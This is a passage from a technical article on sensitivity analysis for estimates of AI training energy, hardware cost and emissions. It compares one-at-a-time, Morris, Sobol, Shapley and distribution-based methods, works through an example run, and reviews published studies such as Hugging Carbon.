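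The carbon intensity of the grid has the largest effect on emissions and none on the other four outputs. PUE ranks first for electricity in this study but last for energy in the example run, again because the input ranges differ. Varying PUE across its range changes the study's electricity estimate by 417 GWh, which is 58% of the median, compared with 19% in the example run. The study's PUE range is probably wider because it has to cover the data centers of a whole industry.

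The result of changing one input in a plan depends on whether the rest of the design stays fixed. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compared ways of supplying power to new data centers and tested their cost model both ways. In the first set of tests, the design of the power system stayed the same. For solar panels with batteries, varying the discount rate (the yearly rate at which future costs count for less) from 3% to 12% changed the cost of energy by 27% to 43%. In the second set, the model chose a new cheapest design after each change, and varying battery efficiency from 85% to 95% moved the cost by about 3% in either direction. These percentages cover different inputs, so they do not show how much redesigning helps. A planner who can still change the design should use the second kind of test, because keeping the design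 fixed overstates how much an unfavorable change would add to the cost. The first kind is right for a training run that has already finished.

### Why depreciation partly cancels itself

Cottier and colleagues also tested their cost estimates one input at a time. Moving the depreciation rate to the ends of its 90% interval changed costs by only −15% and +10% on average, because faster depreciation also makes older chips worth less when training starts. As an extreme case, they tried a rate of 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, which corresponds to a thousandfold improvement in chips over ten years. This is more than double the central rate of 0.14, but it raised costs by only 30%.

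How far the two effects cancel depends on the age of the hardware. If r is the depreciation rate and t is the age of the hardware in years when training starts, the value remaining at the start is the purchase price times exp(−r t ln 10). During the run, the hardware loses value at a yearly rate of r ln 10. For a given purchase price and number of chip-hours, therefore:

hardware cost ∝ r × exp(−r t ln 10)

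Differentiating with respect to r gives the elasticity:

elasticity = 1 − r t ln 10

For new hardware, t is zero and the elasticity is 1, so a 10% higher depreciation rate means a 10% higher cost. The elasticity falls as the hardware ages and reaches zero at t = 1 / (r ln 10), which is 3.1 years for a rate of 0.14. Beyond that age, faster depreciation lowers the cost because the chips have lost so much value by the time training starts.

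| Age of hardware at start | r = 0.10 | r = 0.18 | r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | −29% | +29% | +114% |
| 1 year | −22% | +17% | +48% |
| 2 years | −14% | +7% | +3% |
| 3.1 years | −5% | −3% | −32% |
| 5 years | +13% | −19% | −66% |

The percentages are changes in hardware cost relative to a rate of 0.14. For hardware about a year and a half old, the formula gives −18%, +12% and +23%, which are close to the averages that Cottier and colleagues report. These averages hide large differences between models, since the same change in the rate can raise the estimate for one model and lower it for another.

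A test at only one hardware age misses this. At 3.1 years, moving the rate to either end of its 90% interval lowers the cost slightly, so the tornado chart has a very short bar for depreciation, on one side only. The estimator might conclude that the rate hardly matters, although it would matter considerably if the hardware were two years newer or older. This problem could realistically arise with the H100, which Cottier and colleagues date to September 2022. For a run starting at the end of 2026, an estimate based on the launch price would use an age of about four years, and a 10% higher rate would lower the hardware cost by about 3%. The example run avoids the problem because its $40,000 per chip is already the value at the start of the run.

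Cottier and colleagues also varied when developers receive their hardware and start training. Their main estimates assume that a developer receives its GPUs 90 days after release, and they work backwards from the publication date where the start of training is unknown. Removing the 90-day delay and starting training 15 days later made the hardware older at the start of training, which lowered costs by 4% on average. Extending the delay to 180 days and starting training 60 days earlier raised them by 10%. If every model's hardware were 105 days older in the first test and 150 days newer in the second, the formula would change hardware costs by −9% and +14%. The measured changes are probably smaller because the delay applied only to GPUs, some start dates were known, and energy costs do not depend on the age of the chips.

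None of these tests changed the estimated growth rate of training costs much from 2.4 times a year. An error that multiplies every cost in a dataset by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. Epoch AI gave this reason in its 2023 report for trusting its growth projections more than its projections of dollar costs. It assumed 35% utilization for every system, and using 25% for every system instead would give the same growth rate.

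An error in assumed utilization leaves the estimated growth rate unchanged only if the error is constant over time. If utilization rose from 30% to 50% over eight years while the estimator assumed a constant value, an estimated growth rate of 2.4 times a year would correspond to a true rate of about 2.25. The choice of models had a larger effect. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on TPUs, the estimated growth rate rose to about 3 times a year.

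### The geometric objection

Statisticians have criticised one-at-a-time analysis for leaving most combinations of inputs untested. In the example run, the nine calculations never combine high compute with low utilization. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) express this objection geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*.

If each of three inputs is scaled to a range of length 1, their possible combinations form a cube. One-at-a-time analysis starts at the centre and moves at most half a unit along one axis, so it can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All its points lie within a sphere that just touches the faces. The sphere fills about half of the cube, and the equivalent proportion falls to 31% for the four inputs of the example run and 0.25% for ten inputs. These percentages overstate the coverage, because the points lie only on the axes. Saltelli (2016)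 concluded that with ten inputs the method leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored and may entirely miss important inputs.

The method is nevertheless common. Saltelli and colleagues (2019) took the 20 most cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 fields and discarded those that did not fit. Of the remaining 280, 34% changed inputs one at a time, and 41% used global sensitivity analysis, which varies all inputs over their whole ranges. The other 25% had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. In the more recent review of real options, 94% of papers relied on local methods, which examine changes around a single central case.

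Changing one input at a time is appealing partly because the results are easy to interpret. If only one input has changed, any change in the output must come from it. Saltelli and colleagues also suggest that many researchers lack the statistical training for global methods, or copy the methods they find in highly cited papers.

But their title claims more than their evidence supports. They recorded which method each paper used and whether its model was linear, but did not recalculate the rankings to see how many would change. The geometric argument is similarly limited, because the number of combinations an analysis leaves out matters only if the model behaves differently for them. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis for linear models, in which an input has the same effect regardless of the other inputs' values.

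The energy formula is not linear in GWh, so the effect of changing one input can depend on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction. Moving PUE across its range adds about 7 GWh when compute is at its central value, but about 22 GWh when compute is at the top of its range. In relative terms, the effect is 21% in both cases.

One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for energy if the estimator reads the bars on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithms of the inputs add or subtract. The effect of changing several inputs together is therefore the sum of their separate effects on that scale. Half the length of each bar is the logarithm of that input's uncertainty factor, and adding these half-lengths in quadrature reproduces the logarithm of the total uncertainty factor, 3.3.

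The video study allows a rough check on a more complicated model. Adding the one-at-a-time spreads for electricity in quadrature gives 646 GWh, compared with 684 GWh when Coignion and colleagues varied all inputs together. For emissions, the figures are 358 and 386 kt. Interactions and skewed distributions therefore add little to the total spread in this model, although the agreement does not prove that every input is ranked correctly.

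The objection does apply to depreciation, because the rate's effect depends on the hardware's age, and taking logarithms does not remove this dependence. If the age could be anywhere from one to five years, a tornado chart centred on 3.1 years would rank the depreciation rate far too low. Repeating the chart at several ages would reveal the problem, and a third of the papers in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* repeat their analysis for several scenarios. Such repetition is manageable when the estimator knows which two inputs interact, but testing every combination of three values for each of ten inputs would take 59,049 calculations.

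## Ranking inputs by varying all of them together

A few hundred or a few thousand random combinations of inputs usually give much the same ranking as testing every combination. Most methods of global sensitivity analysis work this way. Because all inputs vary over their whole ranges, the ranking reflects interactions between them and does not depend on a single central case.

### Screening with the Morris method

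The statistician Max Morris published one of the cheapest global methods in 1991. It still changes one input at a time, but from many different starting points:

1. Divide each input's range into a few evenly spaced levels, pick a random combination of levels and calculate the output.
2. Move one input by a fixed step and recalculate.
3. Leave that input at its new value, move another and recalculate, until every input has moved once. This path is called a trajectory.
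4. Start again from a new random point, with the inputs in a new random order.

Each step yields one elementary effect, which is the change in the output divided by the size of the step:

elementary effect of input i = [ f(x with input i moved by Δ) − f(x) ] / Δ

The mean of the absolute elementary effects, written μ*, measures how strongly an input influences the output overall. The standard deviation of the elementary effects, σ, measures how much that influence varies across the input space. Morris originally averaged the signed effects, but positive and negative effects can then cancel out, as *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) explains.

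A trajectory through k inputs takes k + 1 model runs. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of a simulator of the human body, used 20 trajectories through seven inputs, or 160 runs. Each input had four levels, and each step covered two thirds of the input's range.

With the same design, one trajectory for the example run might start at 1.7e25 FLOP, a utilization of 0.35, 0.78 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.10, which gives 11.5 GWh. Raising utilization to 0.60 lowers the energy to 6.7 GWh. Raising compute to 7.2e25 FLOP then brings it to 28.9 GWh, raising PUE to 1.25 brings it to 32.8, and raising power to 1.04 kW brings it to 44.2. Power changed the result by 11.4 GWh and utilization by only 4.8, although utilization is the more uncertain input. The reason is that compute was still low when utilization moved. Averaging over all possible trajectories corrects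 this:

| Input | Mean absolute change per step | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 71 GWh | 36 GWh |
| Utilization | 30 GWh | 24 GWh |
| Power per chip | 17 GWh | 14 GWh |
| PUE | 7 GWh | 6 GWh |

The ranking matches the one in the tornado chart. The standard deviations are large because the inputs interact when energy is expressed in GWh. They don't interact on the logarithmic scale, so all the standard deviations there are zero, and a single trajectory of five runs is enough.

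The method is more useful for depreciation, which has almost no effect in a tornado chart centred on hardware 3.1 years old. If the age ranges from one to five years and the rate from 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, a step in the rate changes the hardware cost by an average of 19% of its central value. Averaging the signed effects would give only 11%, because increases for newer hardware partly cancel decreases for older hardware.

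*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) sorts inputs into three groups by their μ* and σ. If both are small, the input is negligible. A large μ* with a small σ indicates a linear effect, and a large σ indicates a curved effect, an interaction or both. The method can't distinguish a curve from an interaction. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) also point out this limitation in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*. The method also doesn't divide the uncertainty into shares.

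It is therefore mainly useful for screening, which means finding the few inputs out of many that need closer study and leaving the others at their central values. Francom and Nachtsheim tried the method on a model of the strength of metals with ten inputs. With 44 runs, it picked out the same three inputs that ranked highest in an analysis that needed far more computation. The energy formula doesn't need screening because it has four inputs and takes almost no time to calculate. A cost model with dozens of inputs might need it, and so might a slow simulation of a cluster or a power grid.

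### First-order and total-effect indices

To say how much of the uncertainty comes from each input, the usual choice is a pair of indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Both are shares of the output's variance. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is:

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

The inner part, E[Y | Xᵢ], is the average output when Xᵢ is fixed and all other inputs vary. If this average changes a lot with Xᵢ, the input explains much of the variance. Equivalently, Sᵢ is the expected share of the variance that learning the value of Xᵢ would remove.

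The total-effect index asks how much variance would remain if every input except Xᵢ became known:

Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

The total-effect index Tᵢ includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ. With three inputs, for example, T₁ is the sum of S₁, the variance shares for the interactions of input 1 with input 2 and with input 3, and the share for the interaction of all three. Tᵢ is never smaller than the first-order index Sᵢ, and a gap between them means that Xᵢ interacts with other inputs.

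If an estimator can research only one input, the best choice is the one with the highest first-order index, because learning its true value reduces the variance most on average. The total-effect index is safer for deciding which inputs can stay at a single value, since an input with a low first-order index may still affect the estimate through interactions with other inputs. *sensobol* (2021), which describes a software package for these calculations, calls this use of the index "factor fixing".

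If inputs interact, the first-order indices add up to less than 100%, and the total-effect indices add up to more because each interaction counts towards every input involved. Shapley effects divide the interactions among the inputs, so the shares add up to 100%.

### Estimating the indices by simulation

Calculating the indices directly from their definitions would require running one simulation inside another. The usual shortcut starts with two tables of random draws, A and B, each with N rows and one column for each of the k inputs. For each input i, a mixed table, ABᵢ, is made by copying A and replacing column i with the one from B. Running the model on every row of A, B and the k mixed tables takes N(k + 2) runs.

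The results for B and ABᵢ have only input i in common, so any tendency to be high or low together must come from that input. Between A and ABᵢ, input i is the only difference, so the difference in results reflects its total effect. This leads to two estimates:

Sᵢ ≈ average of f(B) × [ f(ABᵢ) − f(A) ] / Var(Y)

Tᵢ ≈ average of ½ × [ f(A) − f(ABᵢ) ]² / Var(Y)

An older version of the first formula multiplies f(B) by f(ABᵢ) and subtracts the square of the mean. Owen, Dick and Chen (2013), in *Higher order Sobol' indices*, recommend the newer version for inputs with small indices.

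For the example run, suppose a row of A contains 8e25 FLOP, a utilization of 0.35, 0.90 kW and a PUE of 1.2, which gives 69 GWh. The same row of B contains 3e25 FLOP, a utilization of 0.45, 1.05 kW and a PUE of 1.1, which gives 22 GWh. Replacing only the compute in A's row with the value from B gives 26 GWh. Replacing only utilization gives 54 GWh, only power 81 GWh, and only PUE 64 GWh. These six runs cover one row, so 1,000 rows would take 6,000 runs, or 12,000 with ten inputs.

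This can be an obstacle for a slow model, though not for a spreadsheet formula. In the metal-strength study, Francom and Nachtsheim used two million runs to get reliable reference values. With about 1,000 runs, one standard method gave unreliable indices and another gave indices with wide error margins. They had more success using 1,000 runs to fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and calculating the indices from that.

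### The example run on two scales

For a product of independent inputs, no simulation is necessary. Owen and colleagues show that what matters for each input is its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a lognormal input, the square of this coefficient is exp(σᵢ²) − 1, where σᵢ is again ln(kᵢ) / 1.645. With σ² for the sum of all the σᵢ², the indices are:

Sᵢ = ( exp(σᵢ²) − 1 ) / ( exp(σ²) − 1 )

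Tᵢ = ( 1 − exp(−σᵢ²) ) / ( 1 − exp(−σ²) )

As before, it makes no difference whether an input multiplies or divides the others. In the example run, σᵢ² is 0.446 for compute, 0.061 for utilization, 0.018 for power and 0.003 for PUE, which add up to 0.529.

These formulas are for energy in GWh, the natural scale. On the logarithmic scale, the inputs' contributions add, so there are no interactions and both indices equal σᵢ² / σ².

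| Input | Share on the log scale | First-order index in GWh | Total-effect index in GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 84% | 81% | 88% |
| Utilization | 12% | 9% | 14% |
| Power per chip | 3.5% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| PUE | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Sum | 100% | 93% | 107% |

On the natural scale, interactions account for 7% of the variance, including about 5% from the interaction between compute and utilization. A run that is both very large and inefficient uses far more energy than the sum of the two separate effects.

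Compute's share is therefore 84%, 81% or 88%, depending on the scale and the index, and all three figures are correct. The log scale expresses uncertainty as a factor, and learning the compute would leave a factor of 1.6 whatever its value. In GWh, the remaining uncertainty depends on that value. The other three inputs would leave a standard deviation of about 4 GWh at 1.7e25 FLOP and about 36 GWh at 1.5e26 FLOP.

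For a product of lognormal inputs, the ranking is the same on the log and natural scales, but the shares can differ greatly if an input is very uncertain. With a factor-of-10 range for compute, utilization would have 3% of the variance on the log scale, but a first-order index of 0.9% and a total-effect index of 6.8% on the natural scale. Someone who reads only that utilization "accounts for 0.9% of the uncertainty" might wrongly conclude that it can be ignored. The scale matters little when all the ranges are narrow. If the developer published its compute, for example, utilization would have 74% of the remaining variance on the log scale and a first-order index of 73% on the natural scale, in GWh.

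Learning an input's value narrows the interval by less than that input's share of the variance, because the interval's width depends on the square root of the variance. On the log scale, learning the compute removes 84% of the variance but narrows the 90% interval by only about 60%. Learning utilization removes 12% of the variance, which reduces the factor for total energy only from 3.3 to 3.1.

For the hardware part of the cost, value per chip and the depreciation rate replace power and PUE as inputs. Compute still accounts for the most variance on the log scale, about 62%, followed by value per chip at 25%, utilization at 8% and depreciation at 4%. A developer that disclosed what it paid for its chips would therefore reduce the uncertainty about cost much more than one that disclosed its utilization.

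### When one limit hides another

In these examples, one-at-a-time analysis would have produced the same ranking. It can fail when the output depends on the tightest of several constraints.

Suppose the supplies of chips and electricity limit a developer's largest feasible training run. The chips would allow a median of 2e26 FLOP and the electricity 3e26, each with a factor-of-3 range. Feasible compute is the smaller of the two. With both at their medians, it is 2e26 FLOP, and raising the electricity limit to 9e26 doesn't change it. Judged by that calculation alone, more electricity would appear useless.

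Both limits are uncertain, and electricity is the tighter one in about a third of cases. Multiplying the whole electricity range by 3 would raise typical feasible compute (its geometric mean) by about 20%. On the log scale, the electricity limit has a first-order index of about 20% and a total-effect index of about 33%. For the chip limit, the figures are 67% and 80%.

A full tornado chart would show part of the problem, because its bar for electricity would extend in only one direction. Lowering the electricity limit to 1e26 FLOP halves feasible compute, but raising it has no effect. The central estimate of 2e26 FLOP is also too high. Either limit can fall below that value, so the median of feasible compute is about 1.65e26 FLOP.

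Inputs typically interact in such models. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) includes an exact formula for the minimum of several inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With two inputs, each has a first-order index of 40%, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 20%.

### Variance shares for models on Hugging Face

*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published analysis of this kind for AI training. It estimates that training 5,227 models emitted about 60,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, give or take 24,000. The models came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, and each had more than 5,000 downloads.

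Few of the models came with enough information to calculate emissions directly, so Wang and colleagues used three methods. They calculated emissions from hardware details or chip-hours if a developer had disclosed them. If only the compute was available, they used a statistical relationship between compute and emissions. For the rest, they used the number of parameters or, if that was missing, the average for similar models.

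To rank the sources of uncertainty, they expressed emissions as a product of three inputs:

emissions ≈ training compute × hardware and overhead × grid emissions per kWh

Wang and colleagues assumed errors of 30% for compute, 20% for hardware and overhead, and 10% for the grid, and drew 1,000 random samples for each. Hardware and overhead combines the efficiency and power of the chips, delays during the run, and PUE. They concluded that compute was the dominant source of uncertainty, contributing 66% of the variance, compared with 27% for hardware and overhead and 7% for the grid.

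This result follows almost entirely from the assumed errors. For a product with modest errors, each input's share of the variance is roughly its squared error divided by the sum of the squared errors:

| Input | Assumed error | Squared | Share from squaring | Share in *Hugging Carbon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 30% | 0.09 | 64% | 66% |
| Hardware and overhead | 20% | 0.04 | 29% | 27% |
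| Grid emissions per kWh | 10% | 0.01 | 7% | 7% |

Random variation with 1,000 samples could account for the differences of two percentage points. The simulation therefore adds no information beyond the assumptions, and the ranking is only as reliable as the evidence for the assumed 30%, 20% and 10%. Any variance analysis of a simple product has this limitation, including the one for the example run.

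Other figures in *Hugging Carbon* point to different errors for different models. An appendix lists typical errors of 5% to 15% for compute when it is disclosed or easy to reconstruct, but 60% to 80% when it has to be inferred from the number of parameters. The appendix also gives ranges for power, utilization, delays and the grid. Using the middle of each range changes the ranking:

| Input | Compute known | Only parameters known |
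|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11% | 86% |
| Hardware and overhead | 64% | 10% |
| Grid emissions per kWh | 25% | 4% |

Models with known compute but incomplete hardware details produced about 60% of the estimated emissions, while those with little or no usable information produced only 7%. For most of the total, uncertainty about hardware and overhead may therefore matter more than uncertainty about compute. Applying a single set of errors to all 5,227 models hides this difference.

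### Checking the estimates against disclosed emissions

Wang and colleagues also compared their estimates with emissions that developers disclosed. They found disclosures for 338 models and removed 46 that were unreliable or implausible. One developer reported 0.04 grams of CO₂ for training a text classifier, which corresponds to about a second of computation on one chip.

For the remaining 292 models, the median error was 32% of the disclosed figure. About 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 82% within a factor of three. The estimate was 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 8,930 disclosed, and 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, compared with 1,900 disclosed.

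These results exclude the largest and smallest errors. Wang and colleagues describe the trimmed sample as the central 95%, but they report dropping the lowest and highest 5%, which leaves 90%. Restoring those models would lower the two success rates by about three percentage points at most. The 46 disclosures removed earlier could matter more. If all of them counted as failures, only about 62% of the estimates would be within a factor of two. Removing them is reasonable if the disclosures were wrong, but the test then covers only disclosures that already looked plausible.

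Even after trimming, the errors were larger than the variance analysis assumed. If 30%, 20% and 10% were the standard deviations of independent lognormal inputs, about 94% of estimates would fall within a factor of two and nearly all within a factor of three. The actual shares were 74% and 82%, which suggests that large errors are much more common than assumed, even among models whose developers disclosed their emissions.

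In a second test, more relevant to the ranking, Wang and colleagues hid some of the information about well-documented models and estimated their emissions again. The median error was 57% when the compute was still available and 99% when only the number of parameters was. If median errors behave roughly like standard deviations, the missing compute accounts for about two thirds of the squared error in the second case. This supports ranking compute first when it is unknown, and it relies on actual errors instead of assumed ones. The evidence is rough because the 57% figure covers 312 models and the 99% figure only 123.

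The errors in this test are also larger than some of the paper's descriptions suggest. Wang and colleagues call the estimates with known compute highly stable because 90% differ by no more than about 1.2 times. But 1.2 is a relative error, so an estimate that is too high by that much is 2.2 times the true value.

### When variance is a poor measure

Variance gives most weight to values far from the mean, so a few extreme values can determine the sensitivity indices when an output has a long upper tail.

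GPT-4's compute estimate has an uncertainty factor of about 31. If compute in the example run had the same factor, roughly half the variance in GWh would come from about one draw in 80,000. In those draws, the run would use more than 280,000 GWh, over 7,000 times the central estimate. More than half of simulations with 50,000 draws would contain no such draw, so the estimated indices could differ widely from one simulation to the next. The indices would also mostly reflect runs that no developer could have carried out.

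Taking logarithms solves this problem for energy, since the logarithm of energy has no long tail. For other outputs, *sensobol* warns that variance may be a poor summary if the distribution is highly skewed or has several peaks. For example, an electricity total that depends on whether a data center opens could have two peaks with few values between them.

Distribution-based measures compare the whole distribution of the output before and after an input becomes known. One of them is the delta index:

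δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ | p(y) − p(y | xᵢ) | dy ]

Here p(y) is the probability density of the output, and p(y | xᵢ) is the density when input i has a known value. The integral is the area between the two curves, and the formula averages it over the possible values of the input. Delta is 0 if the input has no effect on the output, and it can't exceed 1. Taking the logarithm of the output doesn't change delta. In the example run, delta is about 0.55 for compute and 0.11 for utilization. These figures are not shares and need not add up to 1, which makes them harder to explain than Sobol indices.

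The choice of measure can change the ranking. In the metal-strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim found that the input ranked second by Sobol indices was ranked third by delta. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) examined an output with a heavy tail. Wind speed had a far higher Sobol index than humidity, but humidity ranked first on two of the three distribution-based measures. Fixing the wind speed removes the tail, which accounts for much of the variance. Both rankings are valid, since wind speed matters more for the most extreme fires and humidity may matter more for the rest of the distribution.

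For estimators concerned with extreme values, Owen and colleagues suggest replacing the output with 1 when it exceeds a chosen value and 0 otherwise, then calculating the usual Sobol indices. A grid planner could use this to find which input contributes most to uncertainty about whether a run needs more than 100 GWh. Owen and colleagues caution that the replacement can introduce interactions among all the inputs, even if the original output had none, so the planner should look at the total-effect indices as well as the first-order ones.

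## When inputs are correlated

The calculations for the example run have treated its inputs as independent, meaning that knowing the value of one would not change the estimates of the others. Real inputs are often linked. Some links are physical, since a chip that does more arithmetic per second also draws more power. Others come from shared evidence. For example, if a compute estimate and a cost estimate both rely on the same leaked chip count, an error in that count makes both wrong. A link can also be algebraic, when the same quantity enters a calculation twice. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend checking whether the inputs can vary independently before choosing a method, because Sobol indices require independent inputs or independent groups of inputs.

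On the logarithmic scale, a correlation ρ between two inputs adds one term to the quadrature formula:

ln(k total)² = ln(k₁)² + ln(k₂)² ± 2ρ × ln(k₁) × ln(k₂)

The sign is plus if the two inputs move the output in the same direction and minus if they move it in opposite directions. A positive correlation therefore widens the output's range when the inputs are multiplied together and narrows it when one is divided by the other.

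### When utilization cancels out

The energy formula divides compute by peak speed and utilization. An outsider who estimated compute from the hardware has already multiplied chip-hours by the same two quantities, so they cancel:

energy = chip-hours × average power per chip × PUE

Suppose the example run's 5e25 FLOP came from a reported 35 million chip-hours and an assumed utilization of 40%. If utilization was actually 30%, the run performed only 3.75e25 FLOP but still used 39 GWh. An estimator who corrected utilization to 30% but left compute at 5e25 FLOP would wrongly estimate 52 GWh.

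The cancellation also changes the ranking. On this route, the factor of 3 for compute combines a factor of 1.5 for utilization with one of about 2.8 for chip-hours. Of the two, only chip-hours affect energy, so the factor for the total falls from 3.3 to 2.9.

| Input | Share of variance if compute comes from parameters and tokens | Share if compute comes from chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compute or chip-hours | 84% | 95% |
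| Utilization | 12% | 0% |
| Power per chip | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| PUE | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Utilization ranked second in the earlier analysis only because that analysis treated compute as separate information. Utilization still matters on the hardware route if the output is compute instead of energy.

The difference is largest when the developer has disclosed its chip-hours. Epoch AI's range for compute is then still a factor of 3, but the energy is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.3, because of uncertainty in power and PUE. Putting the published compute estimate into the energy formula with its full range would give a factor of 3.3. It therefore helps to know how a compute estimate was obtained before using it.

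Utilization also cancels in the main emissions equation of *Hugging Carbon*, because Wang and colleagues assume that a chip's power is proportional to its utilization. At half the utilization, the chip would take twice as long and draw half the power. Measurements contradict this, since an idle H100 server draws nearly a quarter of the power it draws in demanding training. In the calculation they ran, which the appendix describes, they instead give each type of chip a fixed average power, such as 600 watts for the H100, so utilization doesn't cancel and halving it doubles the energy. At the appendix's utilization of 45%, an H100 uses nearly twice as much energy per operation as in the main equation with the rated 700 watts. The true effect of utilization on energy probably lies between the two versions.

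### When inputs share evidence

Suppose a leak reveals the number of chips in a cluster to within a factor of 2, and the length of the run is known. If utilization is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, compute is uncertain by a factor of 2.2. If the value per chip is uncertain by a factor of 2, hardware cost is uncertain by a factor of 2.7. Both estimates use the same chip count, so their logarithms have a correlation of about 0.6.

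The correlation between compute and cost doesn't affect either range on its own, but it affects any result that involves both. The chance that compute and cost both lie above their 90% intervals is about 1.6%, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. In cost per operation, the shared chip count cancels, which leaves an uncertainty of a factor of 2.2. Treating the estimates as independent would give 3.6. A simulation accounts for the correlation in both cases if it draws the chip count once per round and calculates compute and cost from that draw.

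Shared evidence can also link the inputs of a single estimate. When Wang and colleagues know that a model trained on GPUs but not which ones, they assume NVIDIA's A100, the chip before the H100. That one guess sets three inputs:

| Input | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 312 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.2 |
| Utilization | 35% | 45% | 1.3 |
| Average power | 400 W | 600 W | 1.5 |

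If the developer actually used H100s, the assumed speed and utilization are too low, which makes the energy estimate too high. The assumed power is also too low, which partly compensates. Together, the three errors make the chips' estimated energy 2.7 times too high. Adding them in quadrature, as if they were unrelated, would give a factor of 3.5. The general error formula in *Hugging Carbon* adds errors in speed and power this way. A better method is to draw the type of chip at random and look up its speed, utilization and power together.

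Measurement errors can also be correlated. Newkirk and colleagues took their power readings from only two sets of hardware, and readings from the same source tend to be off in the same direction. They therefore calculated standard errors that allow for correlation within groups of readings. This leaves the fitted formula unchanged but gives a more realistic estimate of its precision.

### When busier chips draw more power

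Newkirk and colleagues describe a server's power as the sum of the power its parts draw, with each part's draw depending on how many operations the server performs. The chips do the arithmetic, memory and connections supply them with data, and fans remove the heat. Utilization and power should therefore tend to rise together. Higher utilization lowers the energy estimate and higher power raises it, so errors in the two partly offset each other.

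The calculations below assume a correlation of 0.7 between the logarithms of utilization and power. The value is illustrative because the formula from Newkirk and colleagues relates power to the operations in one training step, not to utilization. With the ranges for the example run, this correlation implies that a run with 10% higher utilization typically draws just under 4% more power. That is plausible because measured power levels off as the load grows. If power rose linearly from its idle level, the increase would be nearly 8%.

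In the quadrature sum for the example run, the correlation subtracts 2 × 0.7 × 0.405 × 0.223, or 0.127:

| | Sum if independent | Factor | Sum with correlation | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute unknown | 1.430 | 3.3 | 1.304 | 3.1 |
| Compute known | 0.223 | 1.60 | 0.097 | 1.36 |

When compute is unknown, its uncertainty is so large that the correlation hardly matters. Including the correlation narrows the interval for energy only from 12–128 GWh to 12–122 GWh. If the developer has published its compute, including the correlation removes more than half of the remaining variance and narrows the interval from 24–62 GWh to 28–53 GWh.

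### First-order and total-effect indices under correlation

The correlation also changes what the sensitivity indices mean. For the example run with known compute, the values on the logarithmic scale are:

| Input | Share if independent | First-order index | Total-effect index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 74% | 64% | 87% | 76% |
| Power per chip | 22% | 4% | 26% | 15% |
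| PUE | 4% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Power has a first-order index of only 4% because learning its value affects the energy estimate in two opposite ways. Suppose the estimator learns that the chips drew 1.21 kW, the top of the range. This alone would raise the estimate by 25%. But high power is also evidence of high utilization, and hence of fewer chip-hours. This second effect is slightly larger, so the estimate falls by about 6%, to 37 GWh. Once utilization is known, power provides no further information about it and has its full effect on energy, which is why its total-effect index is 26%.

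When inputs are independent, a gap between the two indices means that they interact. Here the inputs don't interact on the logarithmic scale, so the gap comes entirely from their correlation.

The first-order index can also be larger than the total-effect index, which is impossible with independent inputs. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives the example of an output that is the sum of two perfectly correlated inputs. Either input reveals the other, so learning one removes all the uncertainty, and each first-order index is 100%. But if one is already known, learning the other adds nothing, so both total-effect indices are zero.

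Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derived the correlation above which the first-order index exceeds the total-effect index for two inputs in a linear model. For the example run, this correlation is about 0.84. At 0.9, power has a first-order index of 33% and a total-effect index of 16%, because learning power then also provides a lot of information about utilization.

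In the example, the first-order indices add up to less than 80% and the total-effect indices to more than 120%, because the share of variance an input removes depends on when the estimator learns it. If the estimator learns utilization first, that removes 64% of the variance, power then removes another 26%, and PUE removes the rest. If the estimator learns power first, that removes 4%, and utilization then removes 87%. Either sequence accounts for all the variance, but the first-order index measures the share each input removes when learned first, and the total-effect index measures the share it removes when learned last.

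*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that when inputs are dependent, a Sobol index is no longer the percentage of the variance that an input explains. The indices still describe what the estimator would gain from learning an input's value. If a developer that had published its compute also disclosed its power use, the uncertainty factor for energy would stay at about 1.36. Disclosing utilization instead would lower it to 1.20, and disclosing both would lower it to 1.10. A regulator could reasonably ask for utilization first, and for power only if it also gets utilization.

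### Removing or modelling the correlation

Rewriting the model in less dependent inputs is often the simplest remedy. Utilization and power enter the energy formula only as a ratio, which together with peak speed gives the energy per operation:

energy = compute × energy per operation × PUE

An estimator can replace utilization and power with a single input, energy per operation. For the example run, this is about 2.5 trillionths of a joule, with an uncertainty factor of 1.34 if the correlation between utilization and power is 0.7. The three inputs can then be independent, so the ordinary methods apply. However, the estimator needs evidence for the range of the new input, and the ranking no longer shows whether utilization or power deserves more attention.

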